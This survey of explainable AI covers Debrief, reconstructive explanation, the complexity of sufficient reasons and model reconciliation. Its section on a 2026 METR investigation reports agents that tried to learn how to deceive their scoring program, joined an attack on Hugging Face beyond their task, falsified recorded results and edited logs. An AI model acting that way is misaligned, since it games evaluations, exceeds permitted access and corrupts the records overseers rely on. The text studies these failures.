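A fact about a situation is critical if the agent would have decided differently with only that fact removed. To find the critical facts behind the decision to use weapons, Debrief needed seven reruns of altered situations. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which of its properties did.

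The number is low because Soar learns from each rerun. It stores the result as a new rule linking the relevant features of the situation to the decision, and Debrief only has to rerun cases that no stored rule covers. The rules also help if someone later asks about another occasion when the pilot used its weapons, because most of the relevant facts will probably be the same and only the differences need testing. Johnson found that this made explanations faster within a single mission, but he had not yet tested how much carried over from one mission to the next.

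Debrief's explanations are probably faithful, because they come from the procedure that made the decision. They name the facts the decision depended on but leave out the rules that connected those facts to the decision. Johnson considers this omission an advantage, because users of earlier systems had found rule-by-rule accounts too detailed.

The method has to rerun the agent's decision procedure cut off from the outside world, and the procedure must still work as it did when the agent made the decision. If the agent has learned something since, or the developer left a relevant fact out of the memory description, the rerun might produce the same decision for a different reason. When Debrief removes a fact, the agent often tries to re-establish it, and sometimes its decision procedure breaks down altogether, so Debrief has to recognise both cases. Debrief may also miss a decision that the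 agent made because something was absent, unless the developers represent the absence explicitly with a value such as "unknown".

Removing facts one at a time also fails when either of two reports would have convinced the pilot that the aircraft was hostile. Removing just one wouldn't change the decision, so the test would show neither report as having mattered. Debrief could catch such cases by removing facts in pairs or larger groups, but it would need many more reruns.

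Debrief also cannot explain why one option was better than another. It can report that the pilot would otherwise have flown closer, but not what made firing preferable. Langley makes this criticism and adds that the agent followed knowledge its developers had given it rather than generating its own plans. A larger memory would not have helped, because the pilot never compared plans and so Debrief had no comparison to store.

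Johnson showed the explanations to fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve. The pilots found them extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. They also kept wanting to question statements within the explanations, so Johnson added the questions about beliefs. He held these sessions to improve the system, and he reports no comparison with other kinds of explanation. Debrief took over 1,700 rules to build and could explain or describe 66 types of event.

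### Keeping a log instead

Full Spectrum Command stores far more records than Debrief but can answer fewer kinds of question. It is a training game for US Army officers, in which the player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town. The game logs every shot and every change to a unit or its task (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*). A mission lasts 30 minutes to two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records. During the replay, the player can click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. For example, the soldier might answer that 2nd platoon's mission is to clear a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building.

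The system can always answer because users choose from a fixed menu, but none of the five questions is about reasons. Langley says both this system and Debrief can answer questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. However, van Lent and colleagues state that theirs runs no "what if" simulations. It also cannot explain why soldiers should secure the perimeter before the assault, because it stores the steps of each task without their purposes. MYCIN had the same gap, and more logging would not fill it. Van Lent and colleagues favour encoding the principles behind the tactics and having a planner derive the behaviour from them, a remedy much like Swartout's.

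Early versions of the game also explained what smaller groups of soldiers were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep officers' attention on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The mismatches were not apparent from watching the soldiers, so removing the explanations hid a fault in the simulation from officers.

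Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, objected that Debrief and Full Spectrum Command each worked only with the AI system it was built for. Their own architecture copies a simulation's logs and a description of how its characters behave into a separate database, which it uses to answer questions. The same architecture can then serve several simulations, but someone has to get the descriptions into the database, and how much work this takes depends on how the simulation represents behaviour.

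If a simulation uses plans with explicit goals, preconditions and effects, the explanation system can import them automatically. If it uses rules, a developer first has to mark which conditions are real preconditions and which are internal bookkeeping. Ordinary program code is the hardest case, because it may have soldiers throw a grenade before they enter a room without recording why. An expert has to supply the missing goals, and a developer has to write a second description of the behaviour by hand and update it whenever the code changes. If the description isn't updated, the explanations will describe behaviour that the simulation no longer has.

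One of their systems explains the behavior of a virtual doctor. The student plays an Army captain who has to persuade the doctor to move his clinic, and can afterwards ask him questions from a list of 110. In a sample session, the student asks why the negotiation failed, and the doctor replies that he no longer trusted the captain. By asking further questions, the student learns that the doctor's sense of shared goals had weakened when the captain admitted planning an attack.

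This is closer to a reason than anything in Full Spectrum Command, but it took much manual work. Hundreds of rules control the doctor's conversation and reasoning, and Core and colleagues linked only those about trust to English paraphrases. They also found errors in the doctor's model of physical actions when they imported it, much as Swartout had found the mistake about myxedema.

### Reasons from a separate source

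Michael Wick and William Thompson separated explaining from deciding more completely. Their system, REX, uses its own knowledge base to explain the conclusions of expert systems. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), they argue that a trace of detailed steps suits the engineers who maintain a system much better than the people who use it. They say an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and bring in knowledge that the system did not use. They therefore treat explanation as a complex problem in its own right.

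Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which the explainer presents. Traditionally, everything in an explanation starts from the system's trace. A reconstructive explainer takes some elements of the system's reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them. Similarly, Clancey's demonstration program explained MYCIN's rules with causal stories that were easier to understand than the bare rules, but MYCIN did not use these stories to reach its conclusions.

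Wick defends reconstruction by comparing it with how people explain themselves. Human experts cannot recall many details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggests this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. He also says that if a system's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could present a simpler one instead.

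The drawback of a reconstruction is that its simpler strategy is not the one the system used, so it can be clear and still misdescribe what happened. A trace is faithful but can be very hard to follow. How much this matters depends on what the listener wants to know. Wick separates explanations of the world, such as how the heart works, from explanations of a decision, which describe the steps behind it. A physician who wants to know whether a diagnosis makes medical sense can use a good reconstruction, which in effect justifies the diagnosis, even if the program reached it another way. An engineer looking for a fault, or a court deciding who was to blame, needs to know what the program actually did. Langley would not accept a reconstruction as an explanation of the decision.

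Reconstruction is riskiest when the decision is wrong. An explainer that searches for plausible connections may find some even for a mistaken conclusion, and the user will then have more confidence in it. In 1994, Wick hoped, but had not shown, that reconstruction could instead help correct mistakes. He suggested that an explainer trying to justify a rule a system had learned from experience might find exceptions that the learning process had missed, and that the system could then change its reasoning.

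Debrief combines features of both approaches. Like REX, it works out the reasons afterwards and leaves out the individual rules. But it finds the reasons by running the agent's own decision procedure, so it cannot substitute a simpler strategy that the agent never used.

### Inferring motives from the records of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In August, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research published an outside investigation into why the agents had acted as they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated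 from one another, had communicated through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought. These records covered most of Langley's storing step, but retrieval was very difficult. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the team had six days at OpenAI, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to do most of the reading. The agents used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that the investigators could only partly check.

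To study motives, they had the model label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
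| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the main motive as learning about the scoring program for about 60 of the agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

The transcripts also revealed a mistaken belief that helps explain this. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They thought the scoring program would read their transcripts to check that they had used the permitted method, so they wanted to find out how it worked and how to deceive it. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check. Someone who saw only the agents' actions could easily have concluded that they were trying to steal answers.

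METR also checked some transcripts for what the agents knew and how definite their reasons were. The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Many also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful. In such cases, even a complete and faithful record would contain no precise reason.

METR is less certain about the motives than the table might suggest. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they think the two main motives are hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately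 misled the investigators. The labels also depend on each agent's chain of thought being a truthful record of its reasoning.

The records had gaps, and the agents had altered some of them. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Technical resets had erased parts of many transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. The investigators found only obvious small tests, but they might have missed subtler cases. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's system recorded separately. Langley's four steps have the agent keep its own memory, but if an agent has a motive to hide what it did, someone else has to keep the record where the agent cannot change it.

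The investigators also could not rerun the decision, as Debrief does. About 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and METR could not query it. METR could not present an agent with the same situation minus one fact, such as that its task was impossible or that other agents were taking part, and see whether it would still join. METR thinks that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat, but it bases this on reading transcripts rather than on an experiment. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had rewarded or encouraged collaboration in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests.

 

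The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, or whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants full investigations to cover both questions and acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

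## How much computation does a correct explanation take?

Johnson's Debrief needed seven reruns to find the facts behind a simulated pilot's decision. For other systems, the search can take far longer. Even someone who has the exact input and a complete description of the system, and can rerun it at will, may have no practical way to find a short correct explanation. Computer scientists have proved this for several kinds of explanation, under assumptions that most of them accept.

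### Sufficient reasons

Many of these proofs take a correct explanation to be a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, study such reasons for classifiers that give a yes/no answer. Formally, let *f* be a function that takes *n* features, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1, and let *x* be the input in question. A set *S* of features is a sufficient reason for *f*(*x*) if

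*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *z* that has the same values as *x* on the features in *S*.

For example, suppose a bank checks whether a loan applicant has each of four features, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and approves the loan if 3*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* + *d* is at least 4. One applicant has all four features and scores 8. To test whether a set of these features is a sufficient reason for the approval, we set the others to 0, which is the worst case. No single feature is enough, because the largest contribution, from *a*, is 3. Four pairs are enough: *ab* and *ac* score 5, and *ad* and *bc* score 4. The remaining pairs, *bd* and *cd*, score 3.

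Removing one feature at a time, as Debrief does with facts, would find none of these pairs, because the applicant still scores at least 5 after losing any one feature.

The bank now has four equally short correct explanations, and the definition does not determine which one to give. The choice can matter, for example if the law forbids the bank to consider *a*. If the bank cites *b* and *c*, the applicant learns that this approval did not depend on *a*. If it cites *a* and *b*, the applicant can work out that the rule is unlawful, because someone with only *b* would be refused and someone with *a* and *b* would be approved. Darwiche and Hirth similarly use college admissions to show that the reasons behind an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased. An agent therefore needs another basis for choosing, such as what people usually look for in an explanation.

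Sufficient reasons are also correct only in a limited sense, because they describe which outputs go with which inputs but leave out how the system computes them. Darwiche and Hirth take advantage of this by converting a classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same output for every input. But this also means sufficient reasons cannot distinguish between the two ways of adding 36 and 59 described earlier.

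### Why explaining can be harder than deciding

The simplest way to find the smallest sufficient reason is to try every set of features and, for each set, every combination of values for the rest. Four features make only 16 sets. A small greyscale image of 784 pixels makes 2⁷⁸⁴ sets, or about 10²³⁶, so a program needs a shortcut. Complexity theory studies when shortcuts exist, and sorts problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input:

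- PTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. Theorists treat these as feasible.
- NP contains yes/no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, though it may be hard to find.
- coNP is the mirror image of NP. A single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the program could also get instant answers to NP questions.
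- #P contains problems of counting how many solutions there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to compare three kinds of classifier, all of which reach a decision quickly. A decision diagram checks one feature at a time and follows a branch according to the answer. Decision trees are one kind of decision diagram, and the results below cover diagrams that never check the same feature twice on one path. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as the bank does. A multilayer neural network has layers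 of neurons between its input and output.

Besides sufficient reasons, Barceló and colleagues studied the smallest change that would flip a decision. The loan applicant would have to lose two features, either *a* and *b* or *a* and *c*. The researchers also studied how many inputs get a yes when some features are fixed. The bank approves seven of the eight possible applicants who have *a*.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
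|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features flip the decision? | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give a yes? | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Sufficient reasons are easy to compute for linear classifiers because each feature contributes separately. A program can rank the features by how much they support the decision and add them in that order until they guarantee it. In a multilayer network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. The program has to find a sufficient set of features, and even checking a given set means showing that no combination of values for the remaining features would change the decision.

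The proofs for networks rely on a network's ability to imitate any logic circuit. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. With one input, a weight of −1 and a constant of 1, it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which makes it a NOT gate. With *n* inputs, weights of 1 and a constant of −(*n* − 1), it outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which makes it an AND gate. Hard questions about logical formulas can therefore be translated into equally hard questions about networks.

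The result for decision trees is more surprising, because people usually consider trees easy to read. The path that a tree followed is always a sufficient reason, and finding it takes no extra computation. But the path may include features that made no difference, and finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete. Much of the computation for a correct explanation therefore goes into making it short. A network's entire input is also a sufficient reason that takes no computation to find, but it is uninformative as an explanation.

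No kind of classifier is easiest to explain in every respect. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear classifiers than for decision diagrams, but exact counting is harder. That difficulty is less serious because a fast program can approximate the count for a linear classifier to any desired accuracy. Barceló and colleagues show that this is impossible for multilayer networks under standard assumptions.

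They also found some evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. The standard complexity classes do not distinguish deep from shallow networks, because these problems are already hard with a few layers. A finer analysis treats the number of changed features as a separate and usually small quantity. Under this analysis, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on a further unproved assumption and covers only networks whose weights have few digits.

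### Simpler networks and weaker guarantees

Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting the network. A neural additive model processes each feature with its own small network and adds up the results, so features never interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) reports that the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason for the model's decision grows only in proportion to the number of features. Each check determines whether any allowed input would change the decision. This is still NP-hard in general, but modern verification programs can often do it.

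A model that does not let features interact cannot, for instance, count salary only if the job is permanent, and such models are often less accurate as a result. Refaeli and colleagues proved that letting even small groups of features interact makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks.

A stricter test of sufficiency recovers some of the speed. In one example, a feature affects two parts of the model. When the feature is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the feature makes no difference. The stricter test examines the parts separately and adds the worst value from each, −2 and −2, as if the feature could be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. It therefore keeps the feature in the explanation. Any explanation that passes this test is still a sufficient reason, but it may be longer than necessary.

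Another option is to give up certainty. In the loan example, *a* alone does not guarantee approval, but seven in eight applicants who have *a* are approved. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies sets of features that keep the decision the same with probability at least *δ* when the other features take random values. For *δ* = 0.8, *a* would be a good enough reason by itself.

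Such reasons can be shorter, but finding the shortest is no easier. When *δ* is at least ½ but less than 1, the problem is complete for a class called NPᴾᴾ, because the program has to search through sets of features and work out a probability for each set. In practice, it can estimate the probability by trying random values, which works unless the true probability is very close to *δ*. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore considered a version that ignores these close cases, but the search was still hard.

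Finding a set close in size to the smallest is also hard. For *d* features and any positive number *α*, no PTIME method can guarantee a set at most *d*¹⁻ᵅ times as large as the smallest, unless every problem in NP can be solved in PTIME. Returning all *d* features already gives a set at most *d* times as large as the smallest, so a PTIME method can guarantee little better than that.

Wäldchen and colleagues treat every combination of values as equally likely, but loan applicants with high incomes tend to have other advantages too. A reason that holds for seven in eight combinations may therefore hold for a very different share of actual applicants.

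### Finding the responsible part of a network

An engineer may want to know which part of a network produced a decision, as well as which inputs the decision depended on. Identifying this part, called a circuit, comes closer to describing the process behind the decision than giving a sufficient reason does. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard circuits are to find in multilayer networks.

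Adolfi and colleagues define a sufficient circuit, which resembles a sufficient reason, as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a circuit of limited size does this for one particular input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Both problems remain hard even when the network has few layers, and the researchers ruled out fast approximations of five standard kinds.

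They suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits commonly seem to reproduce a network's behaviour on the researchers' test cases and then fail on others. Matching the network on known inputs is an easier problem than matching it everywhere, so a method that does the first may still fail at the second.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify problems that a program can solve quickly. One is to find a circuit of any size that is sufficient for a given input, along with at least one neuron that is essential to it. If the program removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, the last neuron removed was essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal. That circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automatic method, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, finds circuits of this kind.

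Finding the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, such as pictures with dogs and pictures without, also takes little computation. The result explains less about the decision, however, because a neuron can respond to dogs without affecting the output.

These results are for multilayer networks, which language models contain as components. Adolfi and colleagues therefore expect the same difficulties in searching a language model for circuits neuron by neuron.

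### Are real networks as hard as the worst case?

All these results describe the worst case. A problem can be NP-complete because of a few contrived examples, while most instances people care about are easy to solve. The networks in the proofs imitate logic circuits, and a network trained to recognise traffic signs may be nothing like them. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) examines which conditions make explanations easy to compute, and describes the theory as still poorly developed.

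Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure but say that the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which automatic methods found circuits that were too large or did not match the network. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a method can also fail for reasons unrelated to how hard the problem is.

Attempts to compute exact explanations are a more direct test. Programs called solvers can solve many NP-complete problems of practical size, and researchers have adapted them to check claims about neural networks. A common method starts with all the features fixed and releases them one at a time. If the solver proves that no allowed change to the features released so far would alter the decision, the latest one stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. After one pass through the features, none of those still fixed is superfluous.

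The result is minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make it insufficient, but a different sufficient reason may have fewer features. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold to 3. If the program releases *a* first and then *b*, it ends with *c* and *d*, although *a* alone would be enough. A good order would release the least important features first, but choosing it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

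Releasing features in batches saves time, but the program has to check each batch as a whole. Under the original threshold of 4, the applicant still gets the loan after losing *a* or *b*, but not after losing both. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, which searches for releasable batches by repeatedly halving the set of features. Together with other changes, this cut the running time by as much as 90% compared with the earlier VeriX system. Wu and colleagues also found that the size of an explanation helps detect when the network's answer is wrong.

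Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, ran VeriX+ on small networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. They also tried their own system, FAME, as a first stage. FAME calculates a cautious limit on how far each feature could push the network towards a different answer. It then releases a batch if the combined limits show that the answer cannot change. VeriX+ finishes the job with an exact solver. The table gives averages per image:

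| Network | Features kept by VeriX+ | Time | Features kept with FAME first | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

The first of these networks has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Classifying a digit takes about 8,000 multiplications, which the experiment's laptop-class processor can do in well under a millisecond. Explaining the result took 14 seconds, at least ten thousand times as long as the classification.

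The guarantee is also much weaker than that of a full sufficient reason, because it holds only if the free pixels stay within 0.05 of their original values for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Even so, the explanation for the first network's classification of a digit includes 280 of the 784 pixels. Few people would recognise this as a reason, although it is correct.

VeriX+ with its exact solver consistently ran out of time or memory on a larger network, ResNet-2B, which sorts small colour photographs into ten categories. ResNet-2B has five convolutional and two linear layers, so it is still far smaller than a language model. FAME without the exact solver produced explanations, and its main search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. That search released an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, while Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 for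 the complete procedure across the full dataset. The explanations are correct for very small changes to the image, but they keep more than half of it and may contain many pixels that do not matter.

Other researchers have tried to make each check easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a smaller, simplified version of the network and restores detail where needed. In many networks, each neuron is either active or inactive, and a solver normally has to consider both possibilities for many neurons. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues hold selected neurons in the state they had for the original input, which leaves the solver with fewer combinations but can make the explanation apply to fewer inputs. They report explaining deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle,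 although the explanations remain large and complex.

The time needed also depends on the kind of solver. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that one type took hours to explain the output of networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, so the experiments also used another type. Better methods have kept increasing the size of network that a program can explain, and hardness proofs set no fixed limit on that size. But by 2026 exact methods still failed on a network as small as ResNet-2B.

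### Fast approximations

Most people who want to explain a large model use an approximation. LIME, one of the most popular methods, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. LIME is fast because it runs the original model only a limited number of times, and it works for any kind of model.

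SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its players, in this case the features. A feature's Shapley value is the difference it makes when it joins the features before it, averaged over all possible orders. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a version in which the value of a set of features is the expected output when those features are fixed and the rest are random. For the loan applicant, this gives about 0.19 for *a*, 0.11 each for *b* and *c*, and 0.03 for *d*. The values add up to the difference between this applicant's certain approval and a random applicant's 9 in 16 chance of approval.

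Computing Shapley values exactly is #P-hard in general, but fast approximations exist in some cases. Shapley values also give different information from a sufficient reason. They rank *a* as the most important feature and *d* as the least, but they do not show that *a* and *d* together guarantee the loan while *b* and *d* do not.

Approximations that rely on samples provide no guarantee about inputs outside the sample, a criticism Kolárik and colleagues make of LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors uses samples to look for features that seem to determine the decision, and *VeriX* (2022) tested how often it gets them wrong. The experiment kept the parts of each image that Anchors had picked out and altered the rest up to 1,000 times. The network's answer stayed the same throughout for only 37 of 100 explanations for handwritten digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs. It stayed the same for all of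 VeriX's own explanations, which took an average of 175 seconds to produce for a digit and 854 seconds for a traffic sign.

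## How does the listener change the task?

A correct explanation can still fail to answer the listener's question. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders by their features. A bee has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a stinger. A fly also has six legs and five eyes, but only two wings and no stinger. If the program labeled a picture as a bee and gave the six legs and five eyes as its reason, this would help someone who thought the animal was a spider. It would not help someone who thought it was a fly, because flies have both features too.

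### What people expect of an explanation

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He draws four main findings, and each adds a requirement that a system would not have to meet if it only made decisions.

People ask contrastive questions, of the form "why this and not that?", but they often leave the second half unsaid, so the system has to guess which alternative they had in mind. Once the alternative is clear, there is less to explain. In the loan example, the bank had four equally short reasons for approving an applicant with all four features. If she asks why the bank approved her but refused her neighbour, who has only *b* and *d* and scores 3, the answer must lie in what he lacks. Either *a* or *c* would have got him the loan, so the bank doesn't need to mention *b* or *d*.

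People also expect an explanation to select a few causes. An event may have endless causes, and Miller finds that people rarely if ever want them all. They pick one or two, influenced by factors such as how abnormal a cause was and whether anyone intended it. The self-driving car swerved partly because the road was wide enough and its steering worked, but most people would name the jaywalker as the cause. To make the same choice, the car needs some representation of what is normal on a road, which it did not need in order to swerve.

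Miller's third finding is that people care less about probabilities than about causes. A statistical generalisation does not satisfy them without a causal explanation of it. This is a problem for systems that learn from data. In Miller's example, a user asks an imaginary program how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. This answer is faithful, but by Miller's account it is unsatisfying. A biologist could say more, but the program would need another source for that knowledge, just as XPLAIN relied on a model of the heart.

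Finally, explaining is a kind of conversation. The explainer chooses what to say based on what it thinks the listener believes, and the listener can object or ask again. A system therefore has to remember what it has already said, and Miller adds that it may also have to work out what the listener has inferred. In his sample dialogue, the program tells the user that an animal is a spider because it has eight legs, and the user then asks how the program counted them. This second question makes sense only after the first answer, and it calls for different information. Users in Swartout's trials similarly asked several types of question about a single dose.

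These findings are about how people explain things to each other. Miller cites an argument that people will expect the same of machines because they attribute human traits to them, but his survey does not establish this. He presents the findings as a good starting point.

### Correcting the listener's model

The listener may also disagree with the agent about the facts. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) complain that most planning systems had explained their plans in a "soliloquy", using only their own model of the task. A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. An explanation based only on the system's model helps an engineer who knows the system well, but other listeners may judge the plan by a different model, in which it looks foolish.

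Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot tuck in its arm before carrying a block across a room and thinks the step is unnecessary. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is the only correction they need to make sense of it.

Chakraborti and colleagues call this process model reconciliation. Let *M*ᴿ be the robot's model, *M*ᴴ the listener's model and π the robot's plan, which is the cheapest possible plan in *M*ᴿ. An explanation is a set of corrections that changes *M*ᴴ into a new model *M*′, and every correction has to agree with *M*ᴿ. The explanation is complete if

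*C*(π, *M*′) ≤ *C*(π′, *M*′) for every plan π′,

where *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and is infinite if the plan would fail. In other words, the listener can no longer think of a better plan. The robot searches for the complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

Suppose a robot has to reach a room in a damaged building while its supervisor follows its route from outside on an old map. The robot knows three things that the supervisor does not: rubble blocks corridor A, a storeroom is locked, and the lights are out in corridor C. The robot can reach the room through corridor A or corridor B. On the supervisor's map, A takes 5 units of effort and B takes 8. Clearing the rubble would add 4 units to A, for a total of 9, so the robot chooses B.

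Three possible corrections make 2³ = 8 sets, from none of them to all three. The robot starts with the empty set and finds that the supervisor would still prefer A. Then it tries each correction alone. The storeroom and the lights make no difference to the route, but once the supervisor knows that corridor A is blocked, A costs 9 on the corrected map and B looks best. Four of the eight sets include this correction, and all four are complete. The other three add facts that don't affect the route, so "corridor A is blocked" is the shortest adequate explanation.

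*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, relates the method to Miller's findings. The method is contrastive because it compares the plan with its alternatives, selective because it looks for the fewest corrections, and social because it starts from what the listener believes. By default, it rules out every better plan at once so that it doesn't have to guess which alternative the listener has in mind. This can make the explanation longer than a listener with one particular alternative in mind would need. The survey also notes that several explanations may tie for shortest, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Counting corrections is therefore only a rough substitute for the way people select causes.

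A short explanation may also fail once the listener learns more. Suppose Fetch's user accepts that moving requires a tucked arm, and later finds out that it also requires a lowered torso. The user doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically, so the robot now seems to have left out a step. Chakraborti and colleagues define a second type of explanation that stays complete whatever the listener later learns about the remaining differences. For Fetch, it consists of two corrections: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. An agent that will talk to the same person for months has more reason to give the longer explanation.

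These accounts justify a plan more than they explain it. The corrections are true and show that corridor B is the best route. But a robot that always took corridor B out of habit could truthfully offer the same corrections, so they don't show how the robot searched for its plan or which routes it compared.

The corrections are true only because the method requires them to agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, a planner could generate false explanations that contradict that model, and acknowledge that this raises serious ethical concerns. The robot in the example could make its route look best by falsely reporting that corridor A had collapsed completely.

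### Changing the plan instead of explaining it

The robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what its supervisor expects. Suppose that contacting the supervisor counts as 2 units of travel. Corridor B then comes to 8 + 2 = 10 units. Corridor A comes to 9 and needs no explanation as long as the supervisor sees only the route. The robot therefore takes corridor A, although it would have taken corridor B if nobody had been watching.

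Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, build this choice into the planning itself. Their program looks for a plan π and a set of corrections *E* that make

|*E*| + α × (*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) − *C*ₘᵢₙ)

as small as possible. Here |*E*| is the number of corrections, *C*ₘᵢₙ is the cost of the robot's best plan, and α sets how much the robot minds departing from it. The plan must also look optimal to the listener after the corrections. In the example, one correction costs as much as 2 units of travel, so α is ½. Corridor B scores 1 + ½ × 0 = 1 and corridor A scores 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so A wins. For any α above 1, the robot would take B and explain.

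In their demonstration, a robot has to photograph something in a damaged building, but it can't take the route its supervisor expects. With a low α, the robot clears rubble from a passage and takes a route close to the expected one. It still has to give the supervisor one correction, that the expected route is closed. With a high α, the robot takes a shortcut through a collapsed wall and gives three corrections.

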